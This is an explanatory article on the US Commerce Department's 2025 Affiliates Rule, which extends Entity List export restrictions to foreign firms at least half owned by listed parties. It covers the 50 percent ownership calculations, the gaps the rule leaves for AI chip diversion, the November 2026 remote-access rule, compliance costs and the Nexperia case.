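# The 2025 BIS Affiliates Rule on firms at least half owned by Entity List parties

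## Why US export controls were extended to subsidiaries

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms they own. Under this Affiliates Rule, any foreign firm at least 50 percent owned by listed parties faces the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

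### The Entity List and the firms outside it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods, software and technology need a US licence to leave the country or pass from one foreign buyer to another. Most of the requirements depend on the item and its destination, but the Entity List imposes requirements based on who is buying. BIS's predecessor added the list to the EAR in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the list has since widened to include parties involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. By September 2025 it held more than 3,400 parties, according to Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions and corporate ownership.

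A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which parties go on the Entity List. Members need "specific and articulable facts" about a party to list it. The committee can add a party by majority vote, but it must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry.

When a party is on the Entity List, exporters need a licence for the items named in its entry, which in many cases are all items subject to the EAR, and they cannot use most of the usual licence exceptions. This is not formally a ban, but the entry also states how BIS will treat applications, often with a presumption of denial. Some entries carry a footnote that triggers a foreign direct product rule, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology. A separate and narrower Military End-User (MEU) List names military buyers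 and applies to a set range of items.

Until September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard, under which Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches, even those trading under another name, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. Only three entries carried a worldwide licence requirement, and the rest applied only in the country under which BIS had listed the firm. In BIS's example, a Chinese company's listing did not cover its sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

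Under the old standard, a listed company's subsidiaries were not automatically restricted unless BIS listed them too. If BIS listed a server maker in Shanghai, for example, the company could incorporate a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore a week later. A US supplier who screened the subsidiary's name would find nothing, and could sell it many goods that the parent could not buy without a licence. This could continue until the End-User Review Committee learned of the subsidiary and voted to list it, and BIS published another rule. By then, the parent might have set up another subsidiary. BIS had already warned in guidance that selling to a front or shell for a listed firm would probably be a violation, but this applied only if the supplier knew, or had reason to suspect, that the company was a front.

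### BIS's reasons and the rule's origin

The main reason BIS gives for the change is that listed firms could create new foreign companies and deceive exporters into supplying them. BIS also complains of the work of naming affiliates one at a time. It "frequently published additional final rules" to do this, and each addition left open the risk of another unlisted company. An automatic rule shifts much of that work to exporters, who must find out who owns their customers.

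BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which has long treated firms at least half owned by sanctioned persons as sanctioned themselves. BIS argued that exporters should already be checking ownership for OFAC's purposes, so the same standard would cost them less to follow than a new one. It considered 50 percent a starting point and asked for comments on whether to lower it.

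The rule had been expected for some months. Kharon called it "much-anticipated" on its release, and had published an analysis in June 2025 finding that a 50 percent rule would extend controls overnight to thousands of subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government screening list. Drafting may have started even earlier. The rule's docket number begins 250509, and BIS docket numbers seem to start with a date. The number for a set of listings that took effect on 25 March 2025, for example, begins 250324. If the pattern holds, BIS had a file open by 9 May, though this is only an inference from the numbering. That would still be a quick change of position, because in 2024 BIS was telling exporters who asked that the legally distinct standard applied, even to parties under certain Treasury sanctions.

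### Whether the rule was aimed at AI chips

BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), quotes Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who refers only to "loopholes" that undermine national security. Kharon, an outside commentator, describes the aim as choking off the diversion of "advanced tech and other dual-use goods, particularly to China", which is a reasonable interpretation. (Diversion means passing controlled goods to a party or use for which BIS would not have granted a licence.) Neither the rule nor the press release mentions artificial intelligence or chips, and Kharon does not single out AI chips either.

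The Affiliates Rule is better read as a general fix to the restricted-party lists than as an AI measure, because BIS names AI when AI is the reason for a restriction. For example, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published six months earlier, listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a related company for developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The rule matters for AI chips because some of the listed parties buy or sell them.

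The same March 2025 document contains the best example of BIS adding subsidiaries it had earlier left off the list. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud computing and server company, on 2 March 2023, but not its subsidiaries. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) reports that chip suppliers were then trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries. On 25 March 2025, BIS listed six of them, five under China and one under Taiwan. BIS said they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire US goods.

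An automatic rule would have closed most or all of that two-year gap on the first day. The exact extent is unclear because BIS calls all six firms subsidiaries but does not give Inspur's stake in any of them. At least one trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, and a parent can control a publicly traded company with much less than half the shares. BIS would still have needed to list by name any firm in which Inspur held less than 50 percent.

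Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation into Aivres, a server company in California. The investigation found that Inspur renamed its Californian operations Aivres after Inspur was added to the Entity List in 2023, and kept the same offices and staff. Using trade records, the newspaper estimated that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology between April 2024 and February 2026. Over $3 billion of that was servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's latest generation, which went to China through Southeast Asia. According to Asia Times, Nvidia responded that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners who work with it on compliance.

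The Affiliates Rule would not have applied to Aivres even if it had been in force throughout, because it covers only foreign companies and Aivres is American. Inspur's reported stake would also have fallen short of the required half. Asia Times calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary but cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Inspur held 33 percent, while PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* places the one-third stake in Aivres's parent company. If Aivres had been a Singaporean firm, a stake of that size would have counted as a red flag. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS warns industry about added compliance obligations* (2025) describes a red flag as something exporters should resolve through further checks, not as an automatic licence requirement. The exclusion of US firms benefits more than one company. CBS News' *2 California companies are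 buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners.

### What the rule adds to the existing chip controls

BIS already had a stricter test for the most advanced chips. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary of BIS's October 2023 rules, describes a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips going to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore needs a licence for these chips even if no company in the group is on the Entity List.

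When the Affiliates Rule appeared, exporters had some reason to doubt whether the 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still applied to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) traces the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that absorbed part of the 2023 requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and companies wondered whether the 2023 requirement had ended too. BIS did not confirm that the requirement was still in force until 31 May 2026.

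The Affiliates Rule would add fairly little when a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company on the Entity List wants to buy top-end AI chips, because the sale needs a licence anyway. It would make a difference in three other cases.

- **Less advanced goods.** The 2023 requirement covers a short list of high-end processors and the equipment that contains them. An Entity List entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, including older chips and ordinary server parts.

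- **Joint ventures.** A company that is half owned by a listed Chinese firm and half by a Malaysian one may have no ultimate parent in China. Under the Affiliates Rule the 50 percent stake settles the matter.

- **The treatment of applications.** Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case. One of the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) is that controls on particular end users do not prohibit the sale. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, an unlisted subsidiary does not fail that condition merely because of who owns it. With the rule in force, it would inherit its parent's restrictions, often including the presumption of denial.

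The third probably matters most for AI, and it did not exist when BIS wrote the rule.

### The routes an ownership test misses

An ownership test works against the Singapore company in the earlier example, and against chains of such companies, if the exporter can find out who owns them. But much of the reported traffic in AI chips doesn't go through companies like these.

Checking ownership does not catch unrelated resellers, because an intermediary may have no listed shareholders. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the server maker Super Micro, with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to mainland China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Buyers that are listed by name can still obtain chips too. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military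 and is itself on the Entity List, bought two of Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to procurement records cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026).

Other firms have close ties to a listed party but no listed owner. In July 2021, BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a Chinese laboratory supplier. Kharon reviewed corporate records and found that E-Science's majority owner, Minxian Kong, set up a company called Microblox seven days later. Microblox gave the same address and appeared to work in a similar field, and in 2024 a German firm announced a distribution agreement with it. Setting up Microblox looks very like the evasion that BIS describes, but the Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only from listed parties to the firms they own. Kong owns Microblox personally, and BIS had not listed Kong.

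Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, presents the same problem on a larger scale. US officials say it may have broken export controls by helping to move Nvidia chips to China, while Megaspeed says its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) identifies its controlling shareholder as an individual, Alice Huang. No report identifies an owner on the Entity List. On those facts, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered Megaspeed. The 2023 headquarters test would also have been hard to apply, because a Singapore company controlled by an individual may have no Chinese parent company.

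BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, counts six related firms listed with it. The Affiliates Rule was meant to reduce the need to list firms one by one, but while it is suspended, a new company set up by Megaspeed would not be restricted automatically. BIS also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba with business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Under the Affiliates Rule, the Apex listing would extend to companies that Apex owns, but not to its parent, Alibaba.

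Finally, a Chinese company can use chips without owning or importing them, and the firm that buys them may have no Chinese shareholder. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks, holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from Aivres to an Indonesian company that ran them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes another case reported by the Journal, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there.

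### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rented computing in a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) this time named the target, "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", and said the rule was meant to prevent buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The new rule is based on the data centre's customers instead of its shareholders. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Neither the customer nor its parent has to be on any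 list, and the exporter doesn't need to calculate ownership percentages.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores roughly 16,000 on its published specifications, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Jakarta installation has three times as many chips, of a faster generation, and would be well over the threshold if INF Tech could use them all. Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among sites, because BIS adds together the performance of data centres that are networked to run as one. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

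The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. In future, a company like Megaspeed would therefore need a licence for its chips because of its location, whoever its shareholders were. For rented computing, the exporter must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction, which will depend heavily on what data centres are willing to disclose about their customers. This requirement makes the test less strict in one respect than the Affiliates Rule, under which an exporter can be liable without knowing who owns the buyer.

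## How to work out whether a company is covered

BIS has suspended the ownership test until 10 January 2027, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provides for the same provisions to return afterwards. If they do, an exporter will again have to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR, who the parties to the sale are, and who owns them. If listed owners hold at least half of any party, the exporter will then have to work out whose restrictions apply and whether any permission is available.

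### The item, the parties and the lists

The rule applies only to items subject to the EAR. These include American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. The law firm Gibson Dunn writes in its client alert *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) that an item usually stays subject to the EAR when it changes hands abroad. A Dutch distributor that resells American servers to a Malaysian buyer therefore has to run the test too.

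The check needs to cover the other parties to a transaction as well as the buyer. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last revised in November 2025) include end users and intermediate consignees, such as freight forwarders, among those parties. If a listed company owns half of the freight forwarder, the shipment can need a licence even when the customer has no connection with any listed company.

An owner counts as listed if it is on the Entity List or the MEU List, or if it is on the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons (the SDN List) under a sanctions programme that the EAR name. These programmes include those on terrorism and Russia's war in Ukraine, but many others are left out. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS’s New Affiliates Rule* (2025) gives other lists that don't count, including the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and BIS's Unverified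 List of firms whose use of US goods it could not check.

A branch or sales office needs no ownership calculation, because it is legally part of the company. The Affiliates Rule made listings apply in every foreign country, so the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese firm faces the same restrictions as its head office. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that this worldwide scope appears in an explanatory table published with the rule, but that the law firm could not find it in the regulations themselves.

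The office's position during the suspension is also not entirely clear. The legally distinct standard usually left such an office outside the listing, but under the FAQs that BIS revised for the suspension, an entry applies to a listed party "regardless of their location", and to its branches with no country limit. It would be prudent to treat the Malaysian office as restricted in either case.

### Adding up the shares

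Ownership of exactly 50 percent meets the threshold. The exporter adds up the stakes of all owners on any of the three lists. Gibson Dunn gives the example of a company owned 20 percent by an Entity List party, 20 percent by an MEU List party and 10 percent by a sanctioned person. The total is 50 percent, so the Affiliates Rule applies. OFAC's 50 percent rule would not apply, because the sanctioned person owns only 10 percent.

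Coverage depends on ownership, not control, partly because control is harder to measure. A company on the Entity List might hold 45 percent of a firm and choose most of its directors, and the rule still would not cover that firm. BIS does treat a stake of that size, or other close ties such as shared board members, as a red flag.

Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* explains that restrictions pass down to subsidiaries but not up to parents. They also do not pass between subsidiaries of the same parent. If an unlisted parent owns one listed subsidiary and one unlisted subsidiary, listing the first does not automatically affect the second. BIS still advises caution with the parents of listed companies, since it may list the parents later.

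The rule (Federal Register, 2025) includes a worked example. Company A is on the Entity List and needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Company B is also listed, but it needs a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of specifically controlled goods, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own half of C, so the rule covers C and applies A's stricter licence terms to it.

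C owns 50 percent of Company D. The rule also covers D, although A and B together have an economic interest of only 25 percent in it (half of C's half). Once a company reaches the threshold, its whole stake in the next company down counts as a listed stake. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), another law firm's memo, calls this the "light switch" principle, which is OFAC's term. If D owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, although A and B's combined economic interest in it would be only 12.5 percent.

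The same principle can let a company escape when a listed firm owns most of it. In a case that Davis Polk describes, A is the only listed company. It owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic share of C is its direct 40 percent plus 49 percent of B's 60 percent:

40% + (0.49 × 60%) = 69.4%

Under OFAC's method, C is nevertheless unrestricted. A owns less than 50 percent of B, so B is not restricted and its shares in C do not count, which leaves only A's direct 40 percent. If A bought one more percentage point of B, its economic share of C would rise only to 70 percent, but B would reach the threshold. All of B's 60 percent would then count, and the listed stake in C would rise from 40 to 100 percent.

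BIS's guidance did not expressly confirm that C falls outside the rule. Davis Polk thinks BIS would probably reach the same result, because BIS said it was adopting OFAC's longstanding rule. OFAC also defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies that are themselves at least half owned by blocked persons, which excludes B. This seems the better reading, but an exporter relying on it would risk being wrong. A's 40 percent is a red flag either way, and BIS gives advisory opinions on request.

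### Whose restrictions apply

When listed owners together hold at least 50 percent of a company, the company is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them. BIS calls this the "rule of most restrictiveness". It governs the licence requirement, the licence exceptions an exporter can use and the policy under which BIS reviews applications. The rule applies however the shares are divided. If A's terms are stricter than B's, a company owned 15 percent by A and 35 percent by B faces A's terms.

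Troutman Pepper Locke warns that this can give a very small shareholder a large effect. Suppose B owned 49 percent of a company and A owned 1 percent. A's presumption of denial would apply to every item subject to the EAR. If A sold its 1 percent to an unlisted buyer, the listed total would fall to 49 percent and the company's ownership would no longer trigger a licence requirement.

A company can lose a licence exception in a similar way. JSC Integral is on the Entity List, but a licence exception for certain government-related exports can apply to it because of its involvement with the International Space Station. The exception can also apply to a company half owned by JSC Integral, but not if the 50 percent includes shares held by another listed party that does not qualify.

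The strictest terms can apply even when the Treasury has permitted trade with a company. Gibson Dunn gives the example of a company owned 50 percent by a sanctioned person and 10 percent by an Entity List party, where the Entity List party cannot receive any item subject to the EAR without a licence. An exporter of such items to the company would need a BIS licence even if OFAC had issued a general licence allowing trade with it.

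### Goods made outside the United States

Some Entity List footnotes trigger a foreign direct product rule, which can make a product subject to the EAR because of who will receive it. Each of these footnotes has its own product criteria. Nixon Peabody's *BIS Issues Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that, under the Affiliates Rule, a footnote also applies to a company if its listed owners together hold at least half of it, even if the footnoted owner's own stake is far below half.

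BIS gives the example of companies E, F and G. E owns 35 percent of G and is on the Entity List with footnote 3, which relates to military end users and procurement in Russia and Belarus. F owns 15 percent of G and is listed with footnote 1, which has different criteria. The two stakes add up to 50 percent, so the Affiliates Rule covers G. An exporter must check a foreign-made product against both sets of criteria and needs a licence if the product meets either.

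Manufacturers outside the United States therefore sometimes have to check who owns a customer before they can decide whether a product is subject to the EAR. A component made in South Korea on American equipment might need no US licence for most customers but need one for G, because F owns 15 percent of G.

### Subsidiaries outside the rule

The rule exempts a listed company's US subsidiaries, so it would have exempted Aivres. OFAC's rule has no such exemption. According to Gibson Dunn, the rules differ because OFAC blocks a sanctioned person's property, which it takes to include companies at least half owned by that person, while BIS is trying to stop diversion to unlisted affiliates. A US subsidiary still needs any licence the EAR require for its own exports, including exports to its listed parent.

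Some Entity List entries give only an address, with no company name. BIS lists such addresses when they present a high risk of diversion, for example because a corporate services firm there has provided a registered office for many suspect companies. Any company at the address is subject to the licence requirement stated in the entry. That requirement does not extend to the company's subsidiaries elsewhere unless the company is also listed by name or covered through its own owners. BIS reasoned that a subsidiary elsewhere may not pose the same risk merely because its parent is registered at a corporate services address.

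Military end users complicate the check because most of them are not on the MEU List. The EAR restrict exports to any company in certain countries that meets the definition of a military end user, and BIS expects exporters to identify these companies themselves. Ownership by an unlisted military end user does not bring a company under the Affiliates Rule, but exports to the company may still need a licence if it meets the definition itself. The rule does cover subsidiaries at least half owned by firms on the MEU List, and ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS's guidance makes no exception even for hospitals.

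### When the exporter does not know the share

The rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's guidance for exporters. It applies when an exporter knows that a customer has a listed owner but does not know how much that owner holds. The exporter must find out the percentage. If it cannot, it needs a licence on the terms that apply to the listed owner, unless an exception is available. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot avoid this duty by ignoring a press report about a customer's shareholders.

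| What the exporter knows | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Listed owners hold 50 percent or more in total | A licence on the strictest owner's terms, or an available exception |
| Listed owners hold less than 50 percent in total | No licence on grounds of ownership, but further checks if the stake is significant |
| A listed owner holds an unknown share | Establish the share, or obtain a licence or use an available exception |
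| No sign of a listed owner | No licence on grounds of ownership, but the exporter is liable if the rule did in fact cover the company |

A customer known to be 33 percent owned by a listed party is thus easier to supply than one whose listed owner holds an unknown share. For the 33 percent customer, the exporter has to satisfy itself that the goods will not end up with the listed owner. The existing ban on knowingly supplying a front for a listed party applies however small the stake is.

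Red Flag 29 mentions only owners on the Entity List and the MEU List, but BIS's explanatory table treats unknown stakes held by sanctioned persons the same way. An exporter who cannot establish a sanctioned owner's share would be unwise to assume that the red flag does not apply.

BIS enforces the rule on a strict liability basis, so an exporter can break it without knowing, or having reason to know, that a listed party owned the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"*, this is because the restrictions come from lists, not from the parts of the EAR that depend on knowledge. Knowledge does affect the penalty. Davis Polk warns that an exporter who proceeds without resolving Red Flag 29 may face a heavier penalty if the rule turns out to cover the customer.

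BIS tells exporters to base their checks on risk, but it has not said how much checking is enough when nothing suggests a listed owner. ArentFox Schiff's note on the FAQs raises this as an open question. Because liability is strict, an exporter can still be liable after a thorough search, though the search should count in its favour when BIS decides whether to bring a case and what penalty to seek.

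### Licence applications and exclusions

An exporter applying for a licence must name the customer's listed owners, give their ownership percentages and explain how it calculated them. If it could not find the percentages, it must describe the checks it made and why they failed. Under the rule, applicants are to write "Affiliates rule" in Block 9 of the application form, but ArentFox Schiff reports that BIS asked for "50 percent ownership rule" there in its September 2025 FAQs.

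Applying for a licence can help establish whether a customer is covered, even though the usual presumption of denial often makes approval unlikely. If BIS finds during its review that listed parties own less than half of the customer, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests applying to get an official decision on ownership, but doubts that this is practical given BIS's backlog. When the rule took effect, a lapse in government funding was about to stop most licensing work.

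A covered company can also ask BIS to exclude it from the rule by requesting a change to its listed owner's entry. A company with several listed owners may need changes to several entries. The End-User Review Committee can exclude one affiliate or all of a listed party's affiliates if it decides that they pose no significant risk of diversion to that party. The committee's decision must be unanimous because an exclusion changes an entry. Its review is meant to take 30 days, but BIS first conducts an internal review, which can add time.

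BIS expected about 245 extra licence applications and 35 exclusion requests a year. If a company's request succeeds, the exclusion appears in its owner's Entity List entry, so Gibson Dunn expects some screening staff to see the company's name there and wrongly assume that it is restricted.

### The Temporary General License

BIS allowed some trade with newly covered companies to continue for about 60 days under a Temporary General License. The licence applied in two situations:

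- The goods were going to, or moving within, a country in Country Group A:5 or A:6. These groups consist broadly of NATO members and other close US partners.
- The covered company was a joint venture with an unlisted company headquartered in the United States or one of those partner countries. The partner could not itself be covered by the rule, and the goods could not go to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

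A listed Chinese firm's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore could have received goods there under the licence, because Singapore is in group A:6, but one in Malaysia or mainland China could not. A joint venture in China with a German manufacturer could qualify, provided the German company was neither listed nor covered. The licence did not apply to companies covered because of sanctioned owners or remove any other licence requirement, such as the one for advanced chips.

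BIS gave two end dates, 28 November 2025 in the introduction to the rule and 1 December in the regulation itself. The pre-publication text from BIS explains the earlier date as 60 days after the agency filed the rule for public inspection. The later date may come from counting 60 days from publication on 30 September, which ends on Saturday 29 November, and moving to the next working day. Davis Polk presumed that 1 December would prevail because it was in the regulation. BIS suspended the whole rule on 10 November, so the question never had to be settled.

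Under separate relief, exporters had until 29 October 2025 to complete shipments under the old rules if the goods were already on their way when the new rule took effect.

Neither form of relief would help if BIS restored the rule unchanged in January 2027. The Temporary General License would have expired more than a year earlier, and companies would have no transition period unless BIS issued a new one.

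## What compliance cost companies, and the Nexperia case

BIS expected 245 extra licence applications and 35 exclusion requests each year. It estimated that each application would take 29.4 minutes and each exclusion request 15 hours, which comes to only about 645 hours a year in total, or roughly four months' work for one full-time employee. This covers the paperwork sent to BIS, but not the time exporters spend finding out who owns their customers, which they must do whether or not they apply, or any sales they give up.

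### How many companies the rule affected

WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on the ownership of Chinese firms, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities affected by the rule, against roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The count includes companies that cannot buy anything because they have closed or lost their registration, and WireScreen's announcement gives no separate total for active ones. It also includes affiliates of military end users and sanctioned parties, so the "more than fifteenfold" increase WireScreen reports compares affiliates of parties on three lists with parties on the Entity List alone. WireScreen also has a commercial interest in a high count, because the rule gives exporters a reason to buy its data.

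Even so, BIS's figure and WireScreen's could both be about right. If all 245 applications concerned Chinese firms, there would be one for every 80 or so entities in WireScreen's count. Many of those entities probably never buy anything subject to the EAR. When one does, its supplier may drop it as a customer rather than apply for a licence that BIS will presumably deny. Gibson Dunn expects exporters, banks and freight forwarders to avoid affiliates of listed companies even where they could seek a licence. There could therefore be few applications even if a lot of trade is lost, and neither figure measures that loss.

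### Why ownership is hard to check

Before the rule, a small exporter could search for a customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties. That list does not include companies the rule covers only because of who owns them, and BIS warns in its guidance that checking it is no longer enough. BIS has not published a full list of covered affiliates, though it said it might name some of them, so exporters have to trace ownership themselves or pay a company like WireScreen to do it.

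The ownership records exporters need are often incomplete. Gibson Dunn describes China's public company registry as fragmented and subject to official limits on disclosure. Commercial databases are easier to use but rely on the same filings, so they have the same gaps. Chinese companies might also cite laws against foreign sanctions as a reason not to answer an exporter's questions. Russia lets companies that are under sanctions, or at risk of them, hide their founders and shareholders in the state register.

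Outside China and Russia, ownership records may be available, but an exporter may see no reason to check them. Sayari, another company that sells ownership screening, describes Latamfiberhome, a fibre-optic cable maker in Ecuador, in its *BIS50* case studies. Ecuadorian records show that 51 percent of Latamfiberhome belongs to Fiberhome, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Telconet, whose ultimate owner is Ecuadorian, owns the other 49 percent. The Affiliates Rule would therefore apply Fiberhome's restrictions to Latamfiberhome.

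The name "Latamfiberhome" contains the name of the listed parent, so a search for partial matches could have found the connection, although Sayari presents this as a case with no outward sign of a foreign parent and the English version of the company's website mentions none. A subsidiary with an unrelated name would be harder to spot.

### What exporters asked BIS to change

In its *Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates*, the US-China Business Council, a trade group with about 270 American member companies, argued that exporters were halting trade with far more companies than the rule covered because they could not determine who owned their customers. It reported that screening companies were charging "substantial six-figure fees" for ownership data and were not ready when the rule took effect. It also reported delays to critical medical supplies for Chinese hospitals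 with military designations, but named no hospital or supplier.

Some of the Council's evidence is about export controls in general. It cites a member survey in which 56 percent of respondents had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls and 49 percent had lost sales to other foreign firms. The Council published that survey in July 2025, before the rule existed, so the rule could not have caused those losses.

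The Council asked BIS to suspend the rule for 120 days and then narrow it. Its main proposals were:

- **Named listings.** BIS would go back to listing affiliates individually, using the Affiliates Rule only as a backstop.
- **Controlled goods only.** If BIS kept an automatic rule, it would apply only to items on the Commerce Control List, leaving out most ordinary commercial goods.
- **Protection for careful exporters.** An exporter that had checked official records, bought an ownership report and obtained a sworn statement from the customer could rely on the result for a year, unless it learned of credible evidence to the contrary.

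Relying on named listings would bring back the delay the rule was meant to end, such as the two years between when BIS listed Inspur and when it listed Inspur's subsidiaries. Limiting the rule to controlled goods would be a smaller concession on AI, because the most advanced chips are on the Commerce Control List and would still be covered. Ordinary server parts would no longer be covered.

The proposal to protect careful exporters is the strongest of the three. A company set up to deceive its suppliers would sign a false statement, but exporters would also need official records and an independent report to be protected. BIS could no longer penalise some exporters who had unknowingly supplied a covered firm, but exporters would know how much checking was enough, which BIS has not told them.

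BIS anticipated complaints about cost by arguing that exporters should already be checking ownership for OFAC. Gibson Dunn agrees that large exporters probably have the necessary systems, but expects the rule to create much more work for them and a major new cost for smaller firms that had relied on the government's list. The Council adds that OFAC's system has a single list and uses ownership information that the government gathers, while BIS combines several lists and leaves the research to companies.

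Exporters could easily get the calculation wrong, as the Council did in its own letter. In one of its examples, listed company A owns 30 percent of company X, listed company B owns 25 percent, and another listed company owns half of B. The Council concludes that only half of B's stake would count, giving a total of 42.5 percent. But B is itself listed, so its whole stake counts and the total is 55 percent. The total would be the same even if B were not listed, because its half-ownership by a listed company would bring it under the rule.

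There is also a case for a stricter rule. Sayari's other example is Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company that has sent more than 60 shipments of high-priority goods to Russian buyers since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its majority owner, Beijing BDStar, has been on the Entity List since May 2024, but the listing did not cover Harxon until the Affiliates Rule took effect. BDStar has a majority stake in more than a dozen companies, including Harxon. A lower threshold would reach similar companies where the listed owner holds a large minority stake.

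BIS had asked for comments on lowering the 50 percent threshold, though it can already add firms below it to the Entity List by name. The Council instead wanted BIS to consider control. It pointed out that the rule covers a joint venture in which two unrelated Entity List companies each own 30 percent, but not one in which a single Entity List company owns 49 percent and runs the business. The Council's proposed test would exclude the first venture and cover the second, but exporters would have to judge control as well as ownership.

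### Nexperia before the rule

The best-documented company case is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with about 14,000 employees. It makes simple, cheap components such as transistors, which ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) describes as essential for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then sends them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where its plants cut them into chips, package them and test them.

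BIS added Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, to the Entity List on 2 December 2024. Nexperia was a separate company, so under the legally distinct standard it could still buy US technology. Nexperia (2025) stated that the new licence requirements did not apply to it or its subsidiaries.

By then Nexperia had been discussing its Chinese ownership with the Dutch economics ministry for about a year. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Dutch and European managers wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, rejected the plans as "unacceptable".

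US officials raised Nexperia's case with the Dutch government on 12 June 2025, more than three months before BIS published the rule. A Dutch court later quoted minutes of the meeting, in which the US side said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". Replacing the CEO was a condition for an exemption from the Entity List, according to a CNN report on the minutes carried by KION. According to the same court document, the Dutch economics ministry had told Nexperia that a US 50 percent rule was possible.

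Replacing Zhang would not have changed the result of the ownership test, because Wingtech would still have owned Nexperia. But the change might have helped Nexperia obtain an exclusion.

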